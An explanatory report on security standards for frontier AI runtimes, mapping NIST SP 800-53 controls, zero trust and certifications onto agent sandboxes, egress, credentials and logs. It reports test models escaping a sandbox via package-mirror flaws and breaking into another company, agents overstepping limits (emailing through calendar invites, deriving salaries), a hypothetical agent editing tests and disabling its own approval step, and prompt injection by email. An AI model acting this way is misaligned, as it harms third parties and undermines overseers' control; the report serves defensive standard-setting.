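# Security and Safety Standards for the Runtime Environments of Frontier AI Models

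## What is the runtime of an AI system, and what would a standard for it govern?

The runtime of an AI system is the computing environment in which a model acts. It includes the software that runs the model, the tools and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) the model can use, the isolated space where its code runs, and the network and services it can reach. The runtime matters most for agents, which are models that receive a goal and tools and then take a series of actions without a person directing each one. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) working as an agent may write and run programs for hours, and it acts on other computers through the runtime.

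Standards for securing computers, networks and passwords are decades old and were developed for programs that do what their authors wrote. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, three US agencies issued voluntary practices for such environments, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", US federal documents' term for all AI since September 2026.

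### One run, layer by layer

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program and submit the fix to the company's code repository. The run starts in the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the task into one text and sends it to the serving software, which computes an answer using the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

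A language model on its own only turns one text into another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that it has no loop for acting, observing the result and acting again. The harness supplies that loop, and it also affects how well the model performs. The paper cites a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

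The model first responds with a request that names a tool and gives an input for it, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The model cannot run the command itself. The harness checks the request against the permission rules, which determine whether an action goes ahead automatically, needs a person's approval or is forbidden by the operator.

A permitted command then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. The sandbox may be a container, which is a group of processes that runs apart from the rest of the machine but shares its kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach the hardware. The sandbox may also be a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give access to the host machine. OpenAI gave each run its own container before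 July 2026 and required microVMs throughout that research environment afterwards.

The tests fail because a package, a bundle of code that somebody else wrote and published, is missing. Fetching it requires egress, which is network traffic that leaves the environment. An operator can restrict egress by blocking all traffic except to an allowlist of permitted destinations. OpenAI took a further precaution, according to its technical report on the July incident. Its containers fetched packages from an internal mirror that the company hosted instead of contacting the public registries directly, and workloads that needed web pages could get them through a centrally controlled cache. A service like the mirror is part of the boundary because it connects to both the sandbox and the outside, though this is easy to overlook. In July, the agents reached the internet through flaws in the mirror.

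To submit the repair, the agent needs write access to the repository, usually through a token. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, would limit the token to that one repository. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a first design that kept credentials in the same container as the code written by the model Claude. An attacker could therefore reach the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. A narrow token would have reduced the damage, but deciding how narrow to make it requires guessing what the model cannot do with it, and models keep improving. The engineers therefore moved the credentials to where the agent cannot reach them. They connect the repository while setting up the sandbox, so the agent can submit code without handling the token. For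 other services, a proxy, an intermediary program, fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call.

The harness writes events to a log throughout. Anthropic keeps this log outside both the harness and the sandbox, mainly so that if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. This should also help investigators, since code in the sandbox can't directly edit the log. The harness returns the test results to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps.

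A standard for the runtime would set requirements for the safeguards, or security controls, at these points. It might specify how strong the barrier around the code has to be, which destinations an allowlist may contain, how long a credential lasts, or who can alter the log. Sandboxing and permissions need separate controls because either can fail while the other works. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a correctly isolated process that destroys files in its own workspace because the permission rules were too loose. Conversely, permission rules can't restrain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

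Some layers suit a written standard better than others. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a network rule that blocks a connection every time, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags some share of malicious inputs. It considers conventional controls well suited to the execution environment and tool access, while the model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict. An auditor can check a network rule by trying to break it, but it is much less clear what result would count as a pass in a test of a model's judgement.

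The system being inspected may also change. Coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses and configuration. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. Each edit on its own might not look like a loss of control. A certificate issued before the first edit would no longer describe the system, so a standard would have to cover changes during a run as well as the starting configuration.

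### Testing and deployment

Before releasing a model, developers switch off some safeguards to test the most it can do. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs it without the classifiers meant to stop its products from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because testers would learn little about the model's skill from a blocked attempt. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Independent laboratories may also ask for internet access, and OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses such requests.

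The difference in behaviour can be large. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Gertler and colleagues caution that the figure comes from the developer and applies only to that evaluation. It also combines the effects of the harness and the instructions, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

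A test runtime does not need customers' data, but carelessness there is still dangerous because the runtime sits within reach of the developer's research systems and may hold models more capable than any on sale. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity in July. Test runtimes lack the product safeguards, so security depends mostly on the sandbox and the egress rules.

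In deployment, the agent's safeguards are restored, and it has access to somebody's real mailbox, files and passwords. The operator cannot isolate the agent from these because its job is to work with them, so permissions and credentials matter more. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a malicious message that does little harm to a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Responsibility is also divided among more parties than in a laboratory. One company trains the model, another may supply the harness or the tools, and the customer decides what the agent may access, so a standard for deployment has to specify which of them it binds.

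In testing, "sandbox" also has a second meaning. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses it for a whole controlled experiment, including its monitoring, its means of intervention and the evidence it preserves. (A regulatory sandbox is different again, a legal scheme under which an authority supervises a limited trial.) A test runtime is needed both to contain the model and to preserve evidence, because even when containment holds perfectly, the result can be useless if nobody recorded which harness the model ran in.

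### What people mean by a standard

The word "standard" is used for four kinds of text that differ in who writes them and the consequences of ignoring them.

Committees of companies and specialists write consensus standards by agreeing on a common text. A well-known example is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security from two international standards bodies. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards organisation according to its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), maintains standards for proving identity online. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. A company that doesn't meet a standard may lose its certification or customers.

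In the United States, government guidance on this subject comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Such guidance often draws on older texts. When CISA announced advice on adopting AI agents, for example, it recommended that organisations align their handling of agent risks with existing cybersecurity frameworks. Companies face no direct penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, but doing so may count against them later. In the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green expects the October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

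Developers also publish their own commitments, such as the security levels they promise to reach before training or releasing more capable models. A developer can usually revise its own commitments. Breaking one damages its reputation, but has legal consequences only where a law or contract makes the commitment binding.

Legislatures make binding law, and regulators and courts enforce it with orders and penalties. So far, this law covers the runtime only in part. Gertler and colleagues find relevant provisions in the EU's AI Act and in laws of Colorado and South Korea, but none that prescribes a common record of which model ran in which harness.

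The categories overlap. For instance, a harmonised standard is a voluntary text written by a committee, but once the EU cites it, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

### Three threats, and the one that standards were written for

The most familiar threat is an outsider who attacks the runtime directly, for example by exploiting a flaw in its login system or stealing the model's weights. This is ordinary computer crime, except that the weights are unusually valuable, since anyone who copies them has the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside flaws like the one in the login system as risks that agents share with other software.

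An outsider can also steer the agent without tampering with the runtime, by planting instructions in text that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from a stranger with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The agent was supposed to read the email and had permission to send others, so the attacker did not need to break in. In a letter answering NIST's request, Anthropic (2026) concedes that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. A tool hosted by someone else carries a similar risk, because its operator can change what it returns after the customer has approved the tool.

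The third threat is that an agent oversteps its limits in pursuit of its task, without anyone instructing it to. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it was allowed to open. Both agents stay within their technical permissions but act in ways their users never meant to authorise. A defence against injection can start by searching for the malicious text, but these cases involve no such text. The October guidance also distinguishes this threat from injection, since its term "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed.

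Most security standards address threats from outsiders, because traditional software does not pursue objectives. Anthropic reviewed NIST's publications and repeatedly found the assumption that threats come from outside. The agency's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" and gives seven examples, all beginning with "an attacker". An agent using the calendar access that its user granted arguably has lawful authority. Other documents exclude such cases by design. NIST's guide to misuse of AI models leaves out accidents, and its guidance on secure development of AI leaves out deployment and operation. A 2024 draft on generative AI named mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour as risks, but NIST dropped the wording from the final version.

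Anthropic sells agents and argues in the same letter against overly prescriptive rules, so it has an interest in preferring shared vocabulary to firm tests. But anyone can check its reading of the documents, and NIST's own plans are consistent with that reading. In its request, NIST had already listed uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives among the risks it wanted to hear about. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that in November 2026 the agency was considering a separate part of SP 800-61 for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

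The letter does not mention a similar, older concept, the insider threat, which security specialists have long planned for. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as harm through authorised access "whether intentionally or unintentionally", which describes an agent with valid credentials fairly well. However, the methods for catching insiders are less suited to agents. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss unauthorised actions by agents, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several services. The Forum sees a related weakness in common login standards, which rely on predictable behaviour and a single authenticated person or program.

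But many older controls work regardless of motive. A rule that stops a thief from sending stolen files out of a network also stops an agent from looking up the answers to its test, provided the rule holds. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who answered NIST's request widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but need adapting. For the infrastructure beneath an agent, the Frontier Model Forum still points to general security documents, including ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53.

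## What do general cybersecurity standards already require of a runtime?

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is the most detailed general standard relevant to a runtime. It catalogues security controls for every kind of computer system, from smartphones to weapons. NIST issued the current fifth revision in 2020, before companies had agents like today's, and has amended it several times since. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their information systems, including those that contractors run for them. Other organisations may use it voluntarily, so a frontier developer has no general duty to follow it in its own laboratory.

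### How the catalogue works

The controls fall into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and SC for system and communications protection. Each control has a short statement of what the organisation must achieve and a discussion that explains the purpose and gives examples but adds no requirements. Many controls also have numbered enhancements, which add a function or make the control stronger. SC-7(5), for instance, is the fifth enhancement of SC-7, the control on network boundaries. An organisation that selects this enhancement must also apply SC-7. NIST numbers controls and enhancements in the order it added them, not by importance.

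Many control statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. CA-8, for example, requires penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the organisation decides which systems to test and how often. Assessors then judge the organisation against the completed statement, so one operator could pass CA-8 by testing its sandbox every week and another by testing its payroll system once a year.

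No organisation applies the whole catalogue, which has more than a thousand controls and enhancements. A federal agency first rates the system's impact level as low, moderate or high, by the harm that would result if the system or its information lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists a starting set of controls, called a baseline, for each level. The agency then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, adding others that its risks call for, and setting the values that the controls leave open. An overlay is a baseline tailored once for a whole class of systems, so that each operator doesn't have to start again.

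The rating can be too low for a system that runs an agent. A test sandbox that holds only puzzles and public code might be rated low-impact because little would happen if somebody stole or corrupted its contents, even though the agent inside could damage another company's systems. NIST tells officials to consider risks to other organisations and to the nation, so they can assign a higher rating. But the usual questions are about harm done to the system, so the official has to think to consider the harm it could cause.

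### Is the agent a user, a process or untrusted code?

The coding agent in the earlier example has to fix a faulty program and submit the repair. Before applying the catalogue, an operator has to decide whether to treat the agent like a person, a program working for a person, or software of doubtful origin, because different controls apply to each.

The access controls cover users and "processes acting on behalf of users", and a coding agent fits the second description fairly well. On this reading, the agent works under the authority of the developer who started it. That authority may be far too broad, since a developer might have access to dozens of repositories and a live customer database. Enhancement AC-6(8) prevents software from running with higher privileges than the person who launched it, but an agent with all the developer's privileges would comply.

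The operator could instead treat the agent as a user with its own account. The agent's access can then be narrower than the developer's, and its actions appear under its own name in the logs. Some account controls suit this arrangement. AC-2(8) covers accounts that a system automatically creates and deactivates for users it did not previously know, and AC-2(11) allows limits on when and for how long an account may be used. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST favours giving agents their own identities over running them under shared credentials. Other user controls make little sense for an agent. AT-2 requires security training, and AC-2(13) requires the organisation to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals, whom NIST describes partly by their intention to cause harm.

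The programs that the agent downloads or writes look more like untrusted code. CM-7(6) confines chosen user-installed software to an environment with limited privileges. CM-7(7) allows compiled code that comes without source code, or with little or no warranty, to run only in a confined environment and with the explicit approval of designated people. Applied literally, this would stop the agent at every such package until someone approved it. CM-7(5), which requires an allowlist for software, is even harder to apply because the agent's job is to write programs that nobody has listed. The operator can list the compiler and the interpreter, the tools that turn source code into a running program, but then almost anything the agent writes can run through them.

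It seems best to classify the parts separately. The harness is a process with delegated authority, the credentials belong to an account for the agent, and everything that runs in the sandbox is untrusted code. All three sets of controls then apply. The catalogue permits this division but does not require it, so an operator could instead pick the classification with the lightest requirements.

### Access to files, tools and credentials

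AC-6 requires least privilege for users and processes acting on their behalf. For the coding agent, this means the narrow token described earlier. NIST's discussion extends the principle to system processes. AC-6(4) describes an arrangement much like a coding sandbox, in which a program has wide privileges inside a virtual machine but few on other virtual machines or the host.

It is hard to decide what access an agent needs. An employee's duties change slowly, so AC-6(7) calls for a periodic review of privileges. An agent's needs emerge during the run, for example when tests fail because a package is missing. According to Biometric Update, NIST has asked whether authorisation policies for agents should adapt in real time. Adaptive policies would save a person from approving each request, but they would also let an agent obtain more access by describing a plausible need.

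An agent may also try to change the access rules or give its access to others. AC-3(3), which NIST calls mandatory access control, requires a system to prevent users and processes from passing information to unauthorised recipients, granting their privileges to others or changing the rules that govern access. This would stop the self-editing agent in the previous section from disabling the approval step for its own tool, and would stop an agent from starting a helper and giving it its token. NIST considers the control most applicable where a mandate protects classified or other controlled information, so a commercial developer might never consider it for a coding tool.

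AC-25 sets the strictest condition for the mechanism that enforces such rules. It requires a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a resource and must be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which was worried about malicious users on shared computers.

Few harnesses would pass this test if the permission check were the reference monitor. The check has to be unavoidable, but an agent barred from opening a file with one tool may be able to print the same file with a command. It has to be tamperproof, which it isn't if the agent can edit the check's configuration. It also has to be small enough to test exhaustively, which it isn't if it relies on a large language model's judgement. A gateway that handles all outbound network traffic, or the software that separates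 virtual machines, comes closer because both sit outside the agent's environment and do a narrower job.

### The network boundary

SC-7 requires the organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's outer boundary and at important internal ones. Connections to outside networks must pass through managed interfaces, such as firewalls and gateways, and components that the public can reach must sit on a separate part of the network. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, guidance from the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, accepts any technical means of separation, provided no traffic crosses without inspection and authorisation. An operator can therefore meet the separation requirement with software, without separate cabling.

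The base control does not specify what to block, but SC-7(5) requires denying all network traffic by default and allowing it only by exception. This is the most important rule for an agent, and NIST applies it to both incoming and outgoing traffic. Several other enhancements also suit a runtime. SC-7(8) sends chosen traffic through an authenticated proxy, which can block particular addresses and keep a log, while SC-7(28) forbids a direct connection between a chosen system and a public network. Under SC-7(18), a gateway failure must not leave the system in an insecure state, so a crash should block the agent's traffic instead of letting it through.

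The catalogue also protects outsiders to some extent. SC-7(9) requires the organisation to detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, and to record which internal users were responsible for it. NIST's examples are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, false sender addresses and malicious code. An agent that signs in to an outside system with a password it has found would produce none of these, and its traffic might look like an ordinary login. SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent data from being stolen or unintentionally leaked, and to run regular tests. For a developer, that data might include the model's weights.

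A deny-by-default policy still depends on which exceptions it allows. Containers that can contact only an internal package mirror could meet the wording of SC-7(5), yet the agents in OpenAI's test got out through flaws in such a mirror. Other controls cover patching and vulnerability scanning, but these mostly catch flaws that people have already reported, and a capable agent may find new ones. An agent can also leak data through a permitted destination. Our coding agent must be able to write to the repository, so it could copy a secret into a file there without making a forbidden connection.

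### Isolation

SC-39, on process isolation, requires a separate execution domain for each running system process. Each process gets its own region of memory, and none can alter the running code of another. NIST mentions sandboxing and virtualisation as ways of doing this, but notes that commercial operating systems already have the capability. An ordinary laptop can therefore meet the base control, as can a container or a microVM. Containers and microVMs differ greatly in how strongly they isolate processes, but the text gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

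Some entries are stronger. SC-39(1) and SC-49 call for hardware-enforced separation, which NIST regards as harder to compromise than software separation alone. CM-4(1) requires organisations to test changes in a separate environment, and NIST wants enough separation to ensure that tests do not affect live systems. This is the right aim for a sandbox in which models attempt attacks. But if the organisation does not use physically separate machines, it decides how strong the separation must be.

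SC-44, on detonation chambers, is the control that most resembles a sandbox for dangerous software. A detonation chamber is an isolated environment in which an organisation opens suspicious attachments or runs suspicious programs to find out whether they are malicious. The coding agent's operator could use one to check packages before they reach the mirror. A detonation chamber is a poor model for the agent's own environment, though, because NIST intends it to identify malicious code quickly and explicitly not to serve as a long-term environment for observing adversaries. A test of a frontier model has no simple verdict at the end and requires long observation, since the model may do legitimate work for six hours and then try to break out.

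### Logs, monitoring and penetration tests

AU-9 requires logs and logging tools to be protected against unauthorised access, changes and deletion, with an alert if any occurs. It applies to agents with little interpretation. AU-9(2) puts the records on a physically different system or component from the one they describe, so that a break-in at one does not compromise the other. AU-9(7) adds a different operating system, so that the two are less likely to share a flaw. Anthropic's event log, described earlier, is kept separate for similar reasons.

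The standards are less clear about what the log should contain. AU-14 covers recording the full content of a user's session, but NIST treats this as an exceptional measure, for example when an organisation suspects a particular person, and asks organisations to seek legal advice because of the privacy risk. For an agent, a full record is the obvious starting point. The model's written reasoning may be the only evidence of why it made a tool call, but the catalogue has no entry for recording that reasoning.

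SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. The organisation must analyse unusual events and adjust the level of monitoring as the risk changes. Its enhancements include near-real-time analysis, checking outgoing traffic for hidden data, and periodically testing the monitoring tools. SI-4(21) adds closer monitoring of individuals during a probationary period. NIST wrote it for new employees, but it seems equally suited to a newly trained model that nobody has yet worked with.

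Much of this monitoring depends on knowing what is normal. SI-4(13) requires the organisation to build profiles of common traffic and events, and NIST's examples of anomalies include large file transfers, long-lasting connections and unusual protocols. A coding agent may do all three during normal work, and its next task may look nothing like the last. The response can also be slow. SI-4(7) calls for the least disruptive action that would end a suspicious event, which can be a request for a person to respond. An agent that issues commands every few seconds could do a lot before that person reads the alert. By contrast, the October 2026 guidance, as summarised by the National Law Review, calls for operators to build mechanisms that rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent.

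CA-8, on penetration testing, is the control that comes closest to requiring a test of whether the sandbox can contain the model. NIST describes a standard method in which testers start with full knowledge of the system, identify likely weaknesses and then try to exploit them. CA-8(1) requires an independent team, and CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises, which imitate real adversaries more broadly and can include deceiving staff. The test measures resistance within agreed limits of time, resources and skill. An earlier result is therefore of little use once the operator switches to a better model, even if the sandbox has not changed, because the new model is a more skilled potential attacker. NIST regards tests as especially important when an organisation moves to newer technology, which is a good reason to repeat them with each new model, though CA-8 sets no such interval.

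CM-3 covers changes to the harness during a run, which would undermine a certificate. It requires the organisation to decide which changes need approval, review them and keep records. CM-3(1) can block a change until somebody approves it, and CM-3(5) can halt the system automatically after an unauthorised change. These controls work for agents that edit their own configuration, provided the operator has included the harness's files among the items that need approval to change.

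### What the baselines leave out

An agency that relied on its baseline would miss several of these controls. The table follows NIST's allocation. NIST Mapper's *SC-7*, part of an independent index to the catalogue, shows the same levels for the network entries.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | no | yes | yes |
| AC-25, reference monitor | no | no | no |
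| SC-7, boundary protection | yes | yes | yes |
| SC-7(5), deny by default | no | yes | yes |
| SC-39, process isolation | yes | yes | yes |
| SC-44, detonation chambers | no | no | no |
| AU-9, protection of logs | yes | yes | yes |
| AU-9(2), logs on a separate system | no | no | yes |
| SI-4, monitoring | yes | yes | yes |
| CA-8, penetration testing | no | no | yes |

A runtime rated as low-impact would not have to block egress by default. A moderate-impact runtime would, but no one would have to test the block by attacking the sandbox. No baseline includes the reference monitor, mandatory access control, the prevention of data theft or the rule against threatening outgoing traffic, so these apply only if the operator decides that the risk calls for them.

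### Zero trust

NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), calls for a separate decision on every request for a resource, including requests from inside the company's own network, which older network security often trusted. A policy engine makes each decision using the requester's identity, the state of its device and sometimes its recent behaviour. An enforcement point between the requester and the resource then opens or refuses the connection, and access lasts for one session.

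Zero trust adds the most protection after a sandbox has failed, when an agent has already crossed the boundary that SC-7 focuses on. An agent that escapes onto an internal network should gain no access from being there, because each server still requires valid credentials.

Zero trust helps much less with an agent that holds valid credentials. A request from the coding agent to its own repository comes from a known identity on a healthy machine, so the policy engine would normally grant it, whatever the agent plans to write. SP 800-207 discusses software agents, including AI, that help administer a network, and warns that an attacker might induce one to do something the attacker could not do directly, which is close to prompt injection.

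### What a certificate covers

Companies that buy AI services are more likely to ask for a certificate or an audit report than for a list of SP 800-53 controls. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 27001. To get it, an organisation must run an information security management system, a set of procedures for managing security. The organisation decides which part of its business the system covers, assesses the risks, chooses controls, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including logging, network segregation and the separation of development, test and production environments. The organisation records which of them it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.

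ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system may affect individuals and society, and controls on data, documentation, event logs and monitoring in operation. A company can use it to show that somebody is responsible for each AI system and has considered the consequences, which a general security standard would not require.

SOC 2 is an audit report, not a certificate. An accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audit always covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Because a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results,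 a customer can learn more about a particular safeguard from it than from an ISO certificate.

None of the three provides much information about a particular sandbox. A developer's ISO certificates may cover its commercial service but leave out the research cluster where it tests unreleased models. Its SOC 2 report covers the system it described to the auditor, which is normally the one its customers use. Within that scope, the company chose most of the controls itself. Auditors look at policies, interview staff and check samples of records. They might confirm that an egress rule exists and that somebody reviewed it in March, but they would not normally test whether a capable model can escape the container. An ISO certificate also lasts three years, with yearly checks, while a harness can change several times in a week.

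Management still matters to containment, since somebody has to know that a package mirror exists, take responsibility for it and patch it. NIST also publishes tables that match its controls to other frameworks, so that a company can reuse documents written for one framework when working with another. Matched entries cover the same subject but may not be equally strict.

### NIST's adaptations for AI

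NIST has been working on two documents that apply its general standards to AI. The more specific one is a set of overlays for SP 800-53. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring the baselines. Full specification is useful because much of SP 800-53 depends on how the operator fills in the blanks.

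NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 under the name COSAiS. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records that the project was renamed COSIS in October 2026, following the executive order on terminology. The page lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers models that forecast or classify and has little to do with agents. As of its 20 October update, more than a year after the concept paper, the page listed no draft for either agent use case.

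What the agent overlays require will depend heavily on the baseline NIST starts from. The moderate baseline already includes least privilege and deny-by-default egress, but if NIST uses it, the agency will have to add penetration testing, separate log storage and anything like a reference monitor. NIST says the overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so it is unclear how far they will address an agent that harms a third party. Both agent use cases cover organisations that use agents, so a laboratory testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have to look to the developer overlay, which NIST has not drafted either.

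The other document is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework is broader than the catalogue. It lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and leaves the choice of controls open. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a preliminary draft of the profile that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority to each outcome in the Framework. The draft is not binding, but Mondaq expects that regulators and plaintiffs may treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. For a runtime, it can help an organisation notice that it has no plan for monitoring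 agents, but it is too general to settle what the plan should be.

### Are the existing controls enough?

Some security organisations think agents need better use of existing controls more than new ones. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) worked with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, to extend its widely used list of controls to language models and agents. In its announcement, CIS promotes the guides as a way to secure agents "without adopting a new framework", but it also describes unbounded autonomy and the misuse of credentials as risks that traditional controls were never built to address. Both companies help customers secure agents, so they benefit if customers believe the problem is new and a solution is available.

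The October guidance is better evidence for this view. Its technical advice, as The Vanguard USA reports it, includes least privilege, single-use infrastructure where possible, a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway, and red-teaming of the controls before use. SP 800-53 has a counterpart for each of these. The guidance also says senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts. This resembles CA-6, which requires a senior official to authorise a system before it operates. Three security agencies wrote new advice for frontier agents and mostly arrived at controls already in the catalogue, so the catalogue must be close to right.

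The objection that these controls assume a workload that does not look for gaps is partly wrong. NIST explains the reference monitor in terms of determined adversaries, and it repeatedly mentions insiders who abuse their access, including some who delete audit records to cover their tracks. The objection applies better to the baselines, which omit most of the controls aimed at such people, and to the entries on software. SC-39, for example, protects one process from another, and it is easy to satisfy because the typical process never tries to break out. According to the National Law Review, the October guidance tells operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An operator who expected this would choose different controls from the same catalogue.

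So most of the containment problem seems to be choosing the right entries from the catalogue. An operator could already treat the agent as a hostile insider, rate the runtime as high-impact and add the strict entries that no baseline includes. This would be a large improvement on a moderate baseline applied without much thought. It would not help much with an agent that misuses access it needs, such as the coding agent's access to its repository, because the catalogue regulates who may reach a resource far better than what they do with it.

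The catalogue also does not specify how strong a barrier has to be. NIST lets each organisation decide how much time, resources and skill to put into a penetration test. A sandbox that withstands two weeks of work by a good human team has passed a serious test by ordinary standards, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a model in it, and one successful escape is enough to defeat it. The October guidance recommends testing controls with AI systems as well as people, but The Vanguard USA reports that it limits this to cases where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. An operator therefore needs a barrier it already trusts before it can use a model to test another.

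## How strong are the barriers that the standards rely on?

The strength of a sandbox depends largely on what the code inside it shares with the host machine. A container and a microVM both satisfy SC-39, the control on process isolation, although an attacker usually has to defeat much more to escape a microVM. Operators can choose from four main barriers, and the stronger ones are generally slower, less convenient or more limiting in the tasks an agent can do.

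### What each barrier separates

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes on a machine. When a program opens a file or sends data, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. System calls from a container go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw there may let a program escape the container. The benefit is that a container starts quickly and runs most software almost as fast as the host would.

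*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five sandboxes for AI-generated code on the same kind of machine. In Daytona, the only one that uses ordinary containers, the kernel version visible inside the sandbox was exactly the host's. A published kernel flaw that any ordinary program can trigger is therefore also present inside the sandbox until somebody patches the host.

A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the sandbox and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. The best known is Google's gVisor. The sandbox still shares the host's kernel but can reach it only through gVisor, whose filter allowed 84 of Linux's more than 300 system calls in the test. Intercepting calls slows programs that read thousands of small files, and software that needs an unusual kernel feature may not run at all.

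A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep its memory separate from the host's. But it shares the host's hardware and relies on a virtual machine monitor, the program that provides its virtual disk and network card. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the microVM still has to break the monitor. Firecracker, the monitor in a product called E2B, could make only 55 kinds of system call to the host. The operator has to start a kernel and set aside memory for every sandbox, though the leanest microVMs start in well under a second.

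Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes some less obvious drawbacks of a full virtual machine. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, first ran entirely inside one on the user's computer, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The engineers then moved the harness out and ran only code inside. Corporate security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. Stronger isolation can therefore reduce the monitoring that SI-4 calls for.

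A barrier can also make an agent more useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before each risky action. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions and blocks network access by default. The number of requests fell by 84% because the agent could act inside the sandbox without asking.

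Physical separation is the strongest barrier. If a test network has no link to any other, an agent that escapes its sandbox can reach only the other machines on that network. People still have to carry software in and results out, so the isolation depends on how well they control those transfers. The agent can't download a missing package, read current online documentation or submit a fix to an outside repository. It also can't use a model that runs elsewhere, so the operator has to bring the weights and the expensive chips that run them onto the same network as the untrusted code. These restrictions may be acceptable for a dangerous test, but they are impractical for an agent that needs outside access to do its job, such as answering email.

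### Products with the same kind of barrier

How exposed a product is depends on more than the type of barrier it uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel functions associated with known kinds of attack.

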